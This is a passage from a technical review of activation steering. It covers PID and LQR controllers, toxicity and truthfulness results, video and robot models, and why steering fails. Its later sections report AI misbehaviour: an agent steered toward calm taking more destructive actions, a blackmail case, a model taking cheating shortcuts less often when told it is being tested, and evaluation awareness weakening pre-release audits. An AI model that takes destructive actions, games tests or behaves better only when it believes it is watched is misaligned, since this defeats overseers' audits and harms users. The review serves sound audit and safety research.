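The most common feedback controller in industry is the PID controller, which adds up three corrections. The proportional term depends on the current error, the integral term on the sum of past errors, and the derivative term on how fast the error is changing. Nguyen and colleagues apply this scheme across the layers of a network. Their steering vector at layer k is

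u(k) = K_p r(k) + K_i [r(0) + … + r(k−1)] + K_d [r(k) − r(k−1)]

The error r(k) is the difference-in-means vector at layer k, and K_p, K_i and K_d are the weights of the three terms. Using only the first term gives ordinary steering at every layer.

Proportional control can't fully remove an error that each layer reintroduces. Suppose each layer adds back 0.1 of the unwanted property, and the controller removes half of the error it finds. The error stops falling at 0.2, where the controller removes 0.1 and the layer restores it. Even removing all of the error each time leaves 0.1. An integral term grows while any error remains, until it alone cancels the 0.1 and the error reaches zero. But the accumulated sum may be too large by then and push the activations past the target. A derivative term limits this overshoot by weakening the correction while the error is falling.

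Nguyen and colleagues saw all three effects in an untrained network with 150 layers and in Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. They also prove that the integral term cancels only the part of a disturbance that a push through the next layer can produce. In Gemma-2-2B, PID steering reduced the share of toxic outputs from 4.17% to 0.51%, while the proportional term alone reduced it to 0.68%. In Llama-3-8B, the share fell from 5.80% to 0.72% with PID steering and to 1.21% with the proportional term alone. In both of these networks, the advantage over proportional control was about as large as the variation between runs.

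Skifstad and colleagues object that PID steering is effectively open-loop, because it computes its signals in advance. The error r(k) is an average over training prompts, so every later prompt gets the same push. Suppose activations along some direction average 10 for the wanted prompts and 6 for the unwanted ones. With K_p = 1 and the other terms at zero, the push is 4. A prompt that starts at 6 reaches 10 as intended, but one already at 10 ends up at 14.

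The objection holds for individual prompts. However, in one version of the method, Nguyen and colleagues calculate r(k) after steering the earlier layers of the real network. The vectors then reflect the network's average response, which corrects errors common to all prompts without a surrogate.

### Feedback from one token to the next

*Right Token, Right Time* (Eshraghi, Gondara and colleagues, 2026) also uses feedback, but to choose which tokens to steer, keeping the direction and strength of the push fixed. At each token, the controller measures how far the activation falls short of a target along the steering direction. It then steers with a probability that rises with the current shortfall and with a running average of recent ones, so a long drift away from the target leads to more steering than a single dip. With the same share of tokens steered, this method and a simpler one that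 uses only the current token changed behaviour more than the other selection rules tested.

Their proof of stability assumes that alignment responds linearly to steering. Even then, the remaining error doesn't reach zero, because the running average gradually forgets old errors, unlike a true integral. The error is a constant divided by

1 − φ + g(κ_p + κ_i)

where φ is the share of the alignment that carries over to the next token, g is the effect of steering one token, and κ_p and κ_i are the weights of the two terms. With φ = 0.5, g = 0.5 and κ_p = 1, raising κ_i from 0 to 1 increases this divisor from 1 to 1.5 and so removes a third of the error.

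### How Activation-LQR plans its pushes

None of these controllers uses a model of what later layers will do to a push. Skifstad and colleagues add one in Activation-LQR, named after the linear quadratic regulator, a standard method from the 1960s. It has five steps:

1. Set a target for every layer. Let vₖ be the difference-in-means direction at layer k, scaled to length 1, and μₖ its original length. The feature strength of an activation zₖ is the inner product vₖ·zₖ, and its target is λμₖ. The user chooses λ, which is the same for all layers.
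2. Linearize each layer once. Aₖ is the layer's Jacobian at the average activations for prompts with the wanted property, taken at the last token only.
3. Choose a cost. For each layer, it adds a penalty Q on the squared deviation from the target and a penalty R on the squared push. The last layer has its own penalty on deviation.
4. Calculate the gains backwards, from the last layer to the first.
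5. Generate text. At each layer, measure the feature strength and push in proportion to the shortfall.

The fourth step uses the Riccati recursion. Let Sₖ describe how much a deviation at layer k will cost in total if all later pushes are the best possible ones. At the last layer, this is just the final penalty. For each earlier layer,

Kₖ = (Sₖ₊₁ + R)⁻¹ Sₖ₊₁ Aₖ

Sₖ = Q + Aₖᵀ Sₖ₊₁ (Aₖ − Kₖ)

The push in the fifth step is then

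uₖ = (λμₖ − vₖ·zₖ) Kₖvₖ

Suppose each layer's activation is a single number, every Jacobian is 1.2, and all the penalties are 1. The last gain is 1 × 1.2 / (1 + 1) = 0.6. The cost one layer earlier is 1 + 1.2 × (1.2 − 0.6) = 1.72, which makes the gain there 1.72 × 1.2 / 2.72 = 0.76. The earlier layer gets the larger gain because an error there has more layers in which to grow and be penalised. If the penalty on pushes, R, were 9 instead of 1, the last gain would be only 0.12.

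If the target is 5 at every layer and the measured strength is 3, the shortfall is 2 and the push is 0.76 × 2 = 1.52. The surrogate predicts that the shortfall would grow to 2.4 without a push and will fall to 0.88 with it. If the layer's real gain is 1.4, the shortfall is actually 2.8 − 1.52 = 1.28. An open-loop plan would still apply its precomputed next push of 0.53, whereas Activation-LQR measures the shortfall of 1.28 and pushes by 0.77. If the next layer's real gain is also 1.4, the shortfall ends at 1.03 with feedback and 1.27 without it. The surrogate predicted a final shortfall of 0.53, so feedback removes about a third of the error caused by the wrong gain.

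With more than one number per layer, the Jacobian also changes the direction of the push. Take

A = [ 1 0 ]
    [ 2 1 ]

with the feature along the first number, a shortfall of 2, and penalties of 1. At the last step, K is half of A, and the push is (1, 2). Most of it is in the second direction, because the layer would have spread the deviation there. A PID controller with the same target would push only along the feature direction.

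The target is somewhat arbitrary. If the two sets of prompts have average strengths of 10 and 6, μ is the difference, 4, so λ = 1 sets the target at 4, below both averages. Setting the target at the wanted prompts' average of 10 would take λ = 2.5. The researcher finds useful values for λ and the penalties by trial and error.

### Why the same gains work for many prompts

The Jacobians change with every prompt and new token, and recalculating them during generation would take too much time and memory. Skifstad and colleagues instead calculate the gains once and reuse them. They justify this with the Jacobian similarity described earlier, which was near 0.8 in early and late layers of Gemma-2-2B and lower in the middle. They saw the same pattern in Qwen-2.5-3B and two Llama networks. When they mixed programming prompts with Japanese text or adversarial prompts, the Jacobians were more alike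 within each group than between groups.

The similarity score compares the directions in which the layers respond most strongly, weighted by the strength of the response. It doesn't compare the pushes that cause these responses. Consider the matrices

[ 1 0 ]  and  [ 0 1 ]
[ 0 0 ]       [ 0 0 ]

The first responds only to the first number and the second only to the second number, but both respond along the same direction, so their similarity score is a perfect 1. A controller built on one would be useless for the other. Successful steering with reused gains is therefore better evidence for reuse than the similarity score is.

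Even with reused gains, Activation-LQR slowed Llama-3-8B from 47 to 34 tokens per second on a consumer graphics card, and the stored gain matrices took up 2 GB. Much of this overhead seems avoidable when steering one fixed feature, because the push always points along Kₖvₖ and neither factor changes during generation. A programmer could store that one vector per layer instead of a matrix.

### Less toxic and more truthful, at a price

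Skifstad and colleagues tested toxicity five times on 1,000 prompts that tend to provoke offensive continuations. In Gemma-2-2B, Activation-LQR reduced the share of toxic outputs from 4.16% to 0.18%. Perplexity, which measures how hard the text is for another language model, Mistral 7B, to predict, rose from 8.95 to 12.26. Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects, fell only from 54.5% to 53.6%. In Qwen-2.5-3B, perplexity more than doubled, from 8.96 to 22.35, an increase the researchers could not explain.

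They describe the reductions in toxicity as ranging from about 30 times to more than 50 times, but the results vary more than that. The reduction was about 23 times in Gemma-2-2B and only 5 times in Llama-3.1-70B, the largest network tested, where toxicity fell from 5.64% to 1.12%. The toxicity direction transferred well to prompts from a second dataset, a collection of online comments, on which toxicity in Llama-3-8B fell from 7.18% to 0.24%.

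TruthfulQA tests truthfulness with questions that invite common misconceptions. Its score multiplies the share of truthful answers by the share of informative ones, so a network can't do well by refusing to answer. The method raised Qwen-2.5-14B's score from 53.2 to 76.3 but lowered its accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, from 78.8% to 71.7%. Similarly, Qwen-2.5-32B rose from 55.3 to 84.7 on TruthfulQA and fell from 82.8% to 75.4% on MMLU. Losing seven points on general knowledge is a serious drawback for a method meant to make answers more accurate. Llama-3-8B gained 17 points on TruthfulQA with no loss on MMLU.

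The steering direction for this test came from the multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA. The evaluation used the open-ended version, which has the same questions, so some of the improvement may not carry over to other questions.

Reaching a target inside the network also doesn't determine how much the text changes. Skifstad and colleagues steered stories towards football and churches at the same time, with the same λ for both. At λ = 1, 61% of the stories involved football and 18% involved churches. At λ = 2.5, the figures were 90% and 62%.

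### What the Jacobians add

Comparing Activation-LQR with unsteered networks doesn't show whether its surrogate is useful, because the targets and the feedback could explain the improvement. Skifstad and colleagues therefore built a simpler controller, Setpoint-PID. It measures the same shortfall during generation and aims for the same targets, but it uses no Jacobians. The table gives the share of toxic outputs, with perplexity in brackets:

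| Network | Unsteered | Setpoint-PID | Activation-LQR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 4.40% (8.9) | 0.04% (192.0) | 0.04% (11.9) |
| Gemma-2-2B | 4.16% (9.0) | 0.80% (11.7) | 0.18% (12.3) |
| Llama-3-8B | 5.14% (6.7) | 0.66% (8.1) | 0.12% (8.4) |
| Gemma-2-9B | 4.26% (8.3) | 0.20% (8.8) | 0.14% (9.9) |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | 3.26% (8.3) | 0.60% (8.2) | 0.12% (9.0) |
| Qwen-2.5-32B | 3.72% (8.6) | 0.28% (8.9) | 0.22% (8.8) |

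In most of these networks, the simple controller achieved most of the reduction in toxicity. Of every 1,000 outputs from Gemma-2-2B, about 42 were toxic without steering, 8 with Setpoint-PID and 2 with Activation-LQR. The Jacobians helped most in Llama-3.2-1B, where both controllers nearly eliminated toxicity but Setpoint-PID ruined the text.

A second test used only highly toxic prompts and varied λ. At the same λ, Setpoint-PID usually reduced toxicity more, because Activation-LQR is designed to stop short of the target to keep its pushes small. But Setpoint-PID's text generally became incoherent at λ = 2, while Activation-LQR still produced reasonably varied text at λ = 2.5.

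Comparing settings with similar toxicity is more informative than comparing settings with the same λ. In Llama-3-8B, Activation-LQR reached 1.3% toxic outputs with 55% of two-word sequences unique, and Setpoint-PID reached 2.7% with 54%. In Gemma-2-2B, the simple controller, Setpoint-PID, did better, with 0.4% toxic outputs and 58% unique sequences, against 1.0% and 56% for Activation-LQR. At the lowest usable toxicity rates, Activation-LQR had the better combination of toxicity and diversity in four of the six networks, and Setpoint-PID did better in both Gemma networks. The surrogate is therefore useful mainly for strong steering, and not in every network.

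The truthfulness results are just as uneven. The two controllers scored almost the same on Llama-3-8B, at 63.0 and 63.6. On Qwen-2.5-14B, Activation-LQR scored 76.3 and Setpoint-PID 61.5, but Setpoint-PID kept four more points on MMLU. The two were not compared at equal truthfulness, so it is unclear which would have lowered MMLU less.

### Video generators

The same approach can't be applied directly to a video generator because the activations are too large. For a 41-frame clip, the 14-billion-weight version of Wan 2.1 has almost 88 million activation values at each layer, and one full Jacobian would take more than 30 petabytes to store. In *Activation Steering of Video Generation Models via Reduced-Order Linear Optimal Control*, Hong, Chan and colleagues (2026) therefore plan the steering in a small subspace. They run the generator on pairs of prompts that differ mainly in one feature,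 such as the presence of violence, and keep the directions in which the activations differ most. They then use Jacobian-vector products to compute the small matrices for this subspace without computing the full Jacobians.

A video generator removes noise over many steps and runs through all its layers at each step. The controller treats the layers across all steps as a single sequence, and in the main experiments it adjusts the text embeddings that guide the video. Hong and colleagues report fewer unsafe videos than with other methods, while the videos still matched their prompts and kept their visual quality.

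The subspace here is built from differences between prompts, so the small model can miss effects that leave the subspace and later return to the feature. Feedback would detect the result at the next measurement, but by then some layers will already have processed it. Nettasinghe and Joseph's surrogate avoids this risk because its 32 directions come from tracing how pushes travel through the network.

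### Robots

World-action models control robots and also predict how the scene will look as the robot moves. They often fail when someone shifts the camera or the gripper's starting position, or when the image is noisy. In *Steering Robustness into World Action Models via Mechanistic Interpretability and Optimal Control*, Hong, Skifstad and colleagues (2026) steer the activations back towards those of an undisturbed run, using a 64-dimensional subspace and planning each noise-removal step separately. In that subspace, the input directions to which the layers are most sensitive overlapped substantially across 25 inputs from five tasks. The similarity score for language models does not compare input directions.

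These are the average success rates on simulated household tasks, where "fixed push" means adding the same vector regardless of the activations:

| Model and disturbance | Unsteered | Fixed push | Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosmos-Policy, camera angle | 46.0% | 49.3% | 59.3% |
| Cosmos-Policy, gripper position | 61.3% | 63.3% | 72.7% |
| Cosmos-Policy, image noise | 26.7% | 67.3% | 58.7% |
| DiT4DiT, gripper position | 65.7% | 65.8% | 71.7% |
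| DiT4DiT, image noise | 15.6% | 43.3% | 48.9% |
| LingBot-VA, camera angle | 48.0% | 41.0% | 51.0% |
| LingBot-VA, gripper position | 72.0% | 72.0% | 75.0% |
| LingBot-VA, image noise | 59.0% | 38.0% | 56.0% |

On Cosmos-Policy, feedback beat the fixed push by about ten points for the first two disturbances and trailed it by nearly as much for image noise. With 150 trials per average, all three gaps are slightly less than two standard errors, so none is conclusive alone. Hong and colleagues suggest that the fixed push did well on noise because noisy and clean images produce clearly separate activations. In LingBot-VA, disturbed and undisturbed runs were hard to separate with a linear boundary, and neither method helped much, though feedback avoided most of the harm that the fixed push caused.

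Other robot controllers work without a surrogate. *Observing and Controlling Features in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) trains a linear map to read a feature from the activations and adds a correction at each forward pass. *Closed-Loop Neural Activation Control in Vision-Language-Action Models* (Babu, Kotevska and colleagues, 2026) instead uses the measured height or speed of the robot's arm as feedback to adjust the activations of ten neurons in OpenVLA, a robot model with 7 billion weights. One of its controllers is a PID controller, and the other is trained by reinforcement learning, with a reward for both the wanted motion and completing the task.

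Without steering, OpenVLA completed 71.4% of its simulated tasks. Fixing the neurons at a high activation of 20 reduced this to 27.4% when steering for height and 1.8% when steering for speed. The PID controller kept success at 71.0% for height and 72.5% for speed, and the learned controller raised it to 73.9% and 76.1%.

However, the arm's motion hardly changed. On one group of tasks, the target speed was 30 cm per second, but the average speed was 14.0 without steering, 13.9 with PID and 14.0 with the learned controller. A fixed activation of 10 also kept success at 71.3% when steering for height, so much of the advantage of feedback came from comparing it with a fixed strength that was too high. The effect was clearer on a second set of tasks, where the learned controller raised the average speed from 16.9 to 21.4 cm per second and success from 40% to 48.9%. The learned controller also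 has to be trained separately for every task.

### Tracking the wrong direction

Feedback corrects errors in the predicted size of a change, but it depends on measuring the right feature. If the feature direction is wrong, the controller will accurately track the wrong feature. Suppose a direction meant to measure toxicity responds with 0.8 per unit of insult and 0.6 per unit of violence, and the target is zero. A text with one unit of insult and no violence measures 0.8, while a news report with no insults and two units of violence measures 1.2. The controller therefore pushes harder on the harmless news report, whereas a fixed push would be the same for both.

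The controller can't detect the mistake from its own measurements. Adding 2vₖ to an activation raises the measured strength by exactly 2, regardless of how the network uses the addition, and the residual stream carries the addition to the next measurement. In the earlier three-unit network, a controller could hold the first unit exactly at any target without changing the output.

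## When steering fails or does harm

Most reports of failed steering come from experiments without a surrogate. The researcher adds a vector to the real network and finds that the behaviour barely changes, shifts in the wrong direction, or comes with unwanted side effects. These reports show what a useful surrogate would have to predict, but they rarely include the measurements needed to explain the failure.

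### Questions that move the wrong way

In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2026) steered Llama 2 7B Chat on 36 sets of two-choice questions about an AI assistant's behaviour and personality, using difference-in-means vectors computed from seven kinds of training prompt. On average, the vectors from all seven kinds shifted the network's preference towards the intended answer, but on 29% to 43% of the questions, depending on the kind of prompt, the preference shifted the other way.

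The share also varied between behaviours, from 3% to 50%. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025), an earlier paper with the same overall result, used 250 training examples and 500 test questions for each dataset and kind of prompt. On the six least steerable datasets, steering moved the model's preference the wrong way for about half of the questions, and with some kinds of prompt the average preference was worse than without steering.

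If the effects were normally distributed, a wrong-way share of 29% would mean that their standard deviation was about 1.8 times their average, and a share of 43% would mean about 5.7 times. Some of this spread comes from differences between datasets, but even a surrogate that predicted the average effect perfectly would poorly predict the effect on a single question. A wrong-way shift doesn't always change the answer, because the model's initial preference may have been strong.

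Braun found two signs in the training activations that steering would be less reliable. One was that the differences between paired examples pointed in different directions, which fits the layer-by-layer results of *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?*. If two pairs differ by (1, 3) and (1, −3), the steering vector is their average, which has a cosine similarity of only 0.32 with each difference and so describes neither pair well. The other sign was a low d′, the measure of separation that Hundia and colleagues use to choose layers.

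Braun concludes that steering is unreliable when a single direction poorly approximates how the network represents the behaviour. The evidence is correlational. Further support comes from the seven kinds of training prompt, which produced vectors that pointed in clearly different directions but tended to succeed and fail on the same datasets. Rewording the prompts is therefore unlikely to fix a behaviour that steers badly.

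### Reading the direction at the wrong moment

The choice of activations can matter more than the wording. Ye, Ran and colleagues (2026), in *Where Steering Signals Come From*, compared vectors computed from different parts of a conversation. They steered three networks with 7 to 9 billion weights towards 20 targets, such as mentioning coffee, sounding angry or using many emoji. An attempt succeeded only if a language model judged that the reply had the wanted property and was still readable. These are the average success rates:

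| Text used to compute the vector | Last token | Average over all tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction and question | 0.476 | 0.333 |
| Instruction, question and answer | 0.248 | 0.426 |
| Answer only | 0.216 | 0.198 |

The best vectors came from the last token before the reply, when the network had processed the instruction but not yet acted on it. The worst came from the method in the bottom right cell, which averages the activations over text full of emoji, even though this is a natural way to make replies full of emoji. Ye and colleagues conclude that steering works best with activations for what the network is about to do. Qwen was a partial exception, since averaging over the instruction, question and answer did slightly better there (0.527 against 0.506). In a follow-up, prompts that combined an instruction with three worked examples and stopped just before the target behaviour did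 best on all three networks.

For each source of activations, the researchers searched over layers and strengths and kept the best score. This inflates all the scores, but it also means that a badly chosen layer or strength is unlikely to explain the gap. The weaker vectors pointed in less useful directions. A surrogate could have predicted the effect of such a vector perfectly, and the researcher would still have had the wrong vector.

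A direction that controls a behaviour in one setting may also fail to control it in another. *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (Wang, Miehling and colleagues, 2026) compares refusals that come from safety training with refusals by a network told to decline everything, including harmless questions. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a single direction was enough to control the safety refusals. Even five directions did not reliably control the instructed refusals, and the directions for safety refusals did not fully cover them. A researcher who validated a "refusal" direction on only one kind of refusal would overestimate what it controls.

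### Learned features against simpler methods

*AxBench* (2025), a benchmark for steering language models towards given concepts, found that features from sparse autoencoders steered worse than simple baselines, including difference-in-means vectors and asking for the concept in the prompt. This was a setback for the idea that a learned dictionary of features might contain a better direction when a difference in means misses the right one.

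Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, offer a partial rebuttal, using labelled examples to select sparse autoencoder features and describe what each one does. With features chosen this way, the autoencoders came close to the benchmark's reference result for LoRA adapters. The autoencoders therefore contained useful directions, and at least part of the earlier failure came from choosing the wrong ones or mislabelling them.

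The main attraction of learned features is that a researcher can find them without examples of the wanted behaviour, and this result doesn't restore that advantage. Someone who has labelled examples can also compute a difference in means or train an adapter. Other methods have improved too. Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026) note in *What Drives Representation Steering?* that steering vectors trained on example responses, or on preferences between responses, have outperformed difference-in-means vectors.

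Jørgensen and Hansen also found that steering may not require very sparse features, contrary to earlier work. If the same is true of transcoders, a researcher could allow more active features and reduce reconstruction error without losing control of the behaviour. But a good steering score shows only that a feature has the wanted effect at some strength, not that anyone could have predicted the effect from the dictionary.

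### Damage to text, ability and safety

Strong steering can make text incoherent, and so can removing too many directions. In Qwen2.5-3B, Wang, Miehling and colleagues found that removing three or five directions at once began to damage the replies. Their score counts only coherent replies, so it fell as they removed more directions. A score based only on whether the network had stopped refusing would not have shown the damage, because nonsense would also count as not refusing.

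Steering can damage a network's abilities while leaving its text readable. A reply that is fluent and contains the wanted emoji but gets the arithmetic wrong would pass Ye and colleagues' readability test. Detecting lost ability takes separate tests. In such tests, Activation-LQR lowered some Qwen networks' general knowledge scores by seven points, and a power steering vector reduced accuracy on word problems.

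Steering can make a network less safe even when the change seems unrelated to safety. *Section 4b*, an online summary of part of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, describes a case from April 2026. Researchers steered the network towards positive emotions, such as feeling peaceful or relaxed, while it worked as an agent. It deliberated less and took more destructive actions. Steering it towards frustration, paranoia, or a cautious, perfectionist character had the opposite effect. Without steering, activations for positive emotions were also elevated just before destructive actions.

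Most people would expect a relaxed assistant to be at least as safe as a frustrated one, so a developer who wanted a friendlier tone might add a vector for relaxation, test the tone, and never check how the network handles files it could delete. The developer would have more reason to suspect a risk from the desperation feature that led Haiku 4.5 to blackmail, because its name is alarming.

### Steering in pre-release audits

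Some laboratories test a new model for dangerous behaviour before release and publish the results in a system card. In Anthropic's main audit, other language models investigate the new model by putting it through simulated situations, about 4,100 for Claude Mythos 5.1. The results may be too favourable if the new model recognizes the tests, which researchers call evaluation awareness, and behaves better than it otherwise would.

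Telling a model that it is being tested can make a large difference to its behaviour. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) placed Claude Fable 5.2 in an environment designed to tempt it to cheat. The model took a shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line stating that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, the line reduced the rate only from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the work tentative, and the line may also have acted as a hint that cheating was unwelcome.

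Auditors use steering to estimate how a network would behave if it were unaware of being tested. They suppress directions that represent being tested and see whether behaviour gets worse, as Gurnee and colleagues did in the blackmail scenario. In Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, this modestly increased some kinds of misaligned behaviour, mainly cooperation with misuse and with harmful system prompts, and had little effect on other tests. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6* quotes these results and notes that steering made the network mention being tested less often but had much less effect on its unspoken awareness.

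Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 (June 2026) includes another test that suppresses representations of evaluation awareness. It also covers grader awareness, a related state in which the network represents its work as something that will be scored. Grader awareness increased during training and was lower in deployment than in training. When researchers steered against it in coding environments, the network's communication patterns changed. This can complicate an audit, because a judge reading the network's messages may score them differently even if the underlying actions are the same.

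These experiments need the same controls as any other steering test. If adding random vectors of equal length increases cooperation with misuse just as much, the increase is not evidence about evaluation awareness. A stricter comparison would use directions for states likely to accompany evaluation awareness, such as suspicion of the user or general caution.

Accidentally lowering suspicion is a particular concern. Suppose a push lowers evaluation awareness by 0.8 and suspicion by 0.6, and the network's refusals depend only on suspicion. Refusals fall, and the auditor wrongly concludes that the network had behaved well because it recognized the test. With real users, its suspicion is intact and it refuses as before, so the auditor has overestimated the danger. The auditor could check by adding 0.6 back along the direction for suspicion. If refusals return while evaluation awareness stays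 low, the loss of suspicion caused the change.

Anthropic raised a similar possibility for Opus 4.6. The network may recognize misuse partly by considering whether a request is a test, and it may do this with real users too. Suppressing its awareness of being tested would then disable a safeguard that normally works. Mowshowitz remarks that this should not be hard to test. One way would be to measure the same awareness during real attempts at misuse. If it is as high there as in the audit, the unsteered results are probably the better guide to how the network will behave after release.

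Steering can also falsely reassure an auditor. If most of the awareness remains after steering, unchanged behaviour is weak evidence that the awareness doesn't matter. Steering that makes the network less competent could also hide a danger, because the network needs skill to carry out sabotage.

Researchers can check a steering result by using another intervention with different side effects. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk from the research organization FAR.AI, describes editing a model's written reasoning without touching its activations. Deleting thoughts about being tested increased covert misbehaviour, and inserting such thoughts from another run reduced it. The effect was clear but incomplete, possibly because deleting a written thought leaves the underlying awareness in place. If steering and edited reasoning changed the same network's behaviour in the same way, a flaw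 in the steering vector would be less likely to explain the change.

Reading a network's awareness of being tested is no substitute for changing it. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) describes a tool that translates activations into sentences. In one long simulated conversation, Mythos 5.1 gave good support to a user who had become dependent on it. The tool's sentences described the conversation as a graded exercise, although nobody in it had mentioned grading. This suggests that the network represented the conversation as a test, but it doesn't show whether the network would have treated a real user differently.

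For Mythos 5.2, the subject of the next card, a judge using such readings linked evaluation awareness to a concrete choice by the network in 43% of audit transcripts, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. cheema (2026) objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the card gives little idea of how much the awareness changed behaviour, or in which direction. Steering could help to answer that if the auditor can rule out its side effects.

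### Tracing a failure to its cause

An intervention can fail for at least five reasons, and each needs a different fix. Suppose a surrogate predicts that a push will raise an internal honesty score by 2, but the network's answers don't become more honest.

If the score does rise by 2 but the intended behaviour doesn't follow, the target direction is probably wrong, because the network reached the planned state. The result is more convincing if this direction fails at every strength and layer and another direction succeeds. The angle between the two vectors isn't enough to show whether they affect the network differently. Cheng and colleagues computed a refusal vector in three ways and found cosine similarities of only 0.10 to 0.42, yet the vectors acted through largely the same connections.

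If the score doesn't rise by 2, the researcher can try a push one-twentieth as large, which should raise it by 0.1. A rise of only 0.03 would mean the surrogate is wrong even for small pushes. A likely cause is whatever the surrogate holds fixed, though how much that matters depends on the behaviour. When Cheng and colleagues held all attention weights at their unsteered values, refusal steering in three networks lost only 8.83% of its performance. A surrogate with fixed attention would therefore lose little on refusal, but it would fail on the rhyming couplets, where attention retrieves the rhyme.

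Suppose instead that the small push works as predicted but the full push raises the score by only 0.7. The full push has probably left the surrogate's valid range. Compensation by later layers can look much the same, so the researcher should repeat the full push with all later blocks held fixed, as in the test for self-repair. If the score then rises by 0.5, the later blocks still add 0.2 when they are free to respond, but this is much less than the 1.5 that the surrogate predicted. If the score had risen by only 0.3 with the later blocks free to respond, they would be reducing the push's effect, which is compensation. The two causes can overlap, since a backup component may become active only when the push is large.

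The fifth cause is that the push improves the target but harms another output. For example, the answers become more honest, as planned, but the network also gets worse at arithmetic or more reckless with files. The researcher can detect this only by measuring the other output, and can then calculate the push's expected first-order effect on it. If the calculation predicts the damage, the researcher could have foreseen it with a surrogate that included this output, and a different push might avoid it.

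By these tests, the reported failures can be assigned only provisionally:

| Failure | Most likely cause | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Vectors from answer text steer poorly (Ye and colleagues) | Wrong direction | Little doubt, because the search covered many layers and strengths |
| Sparse autoencoder features lose to baselines (*AxBench*) | Wrong direction, at least in part | Old and new features compared in the same dictionary, over all strengths |
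| Questions move the wrong way (Braun) | Wrong direction for those questions | The derivative of the preference along the vector, for each question |
| Removing several directions damages text (Wang, Miehling and colleagues) | Push outside the valid range, or an output nobody modelled | Partial removal, with coherence measured at each step |
| Positive emotions increase destructive actions (*Section 4b*) | Output nobody modelled | A first-order prediction of the effect on deliberation |
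| Unstated evaluation awareness survives steering (Mowshowitz) | Wrong or incomplete direction, or compensation | The same push with later blocks held fixed |

For each question that moved the wrong way in Braun's result, a single backward pass would give the missing measurement, the slope of the preference along the steering vector. If the slope is negative, the vector was wrong for that question and the researcher needs a different direction. A surrogate fitted to that prompt would have predicted the reversal. If the slope is positive, the push went in the right direction at first and then too far, so a weaker push may be enough.

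None of the failures in the table can be attributed to surrogate error, but this isn't evidence that surrogates are reliable. Most studies of steering failures don't use a surrogate, and most of those that do don't compare its predictions with the network's response on the prompts where steering went wrong. We therefore don't yet know how much of the harm from steering comes from surrogate error.
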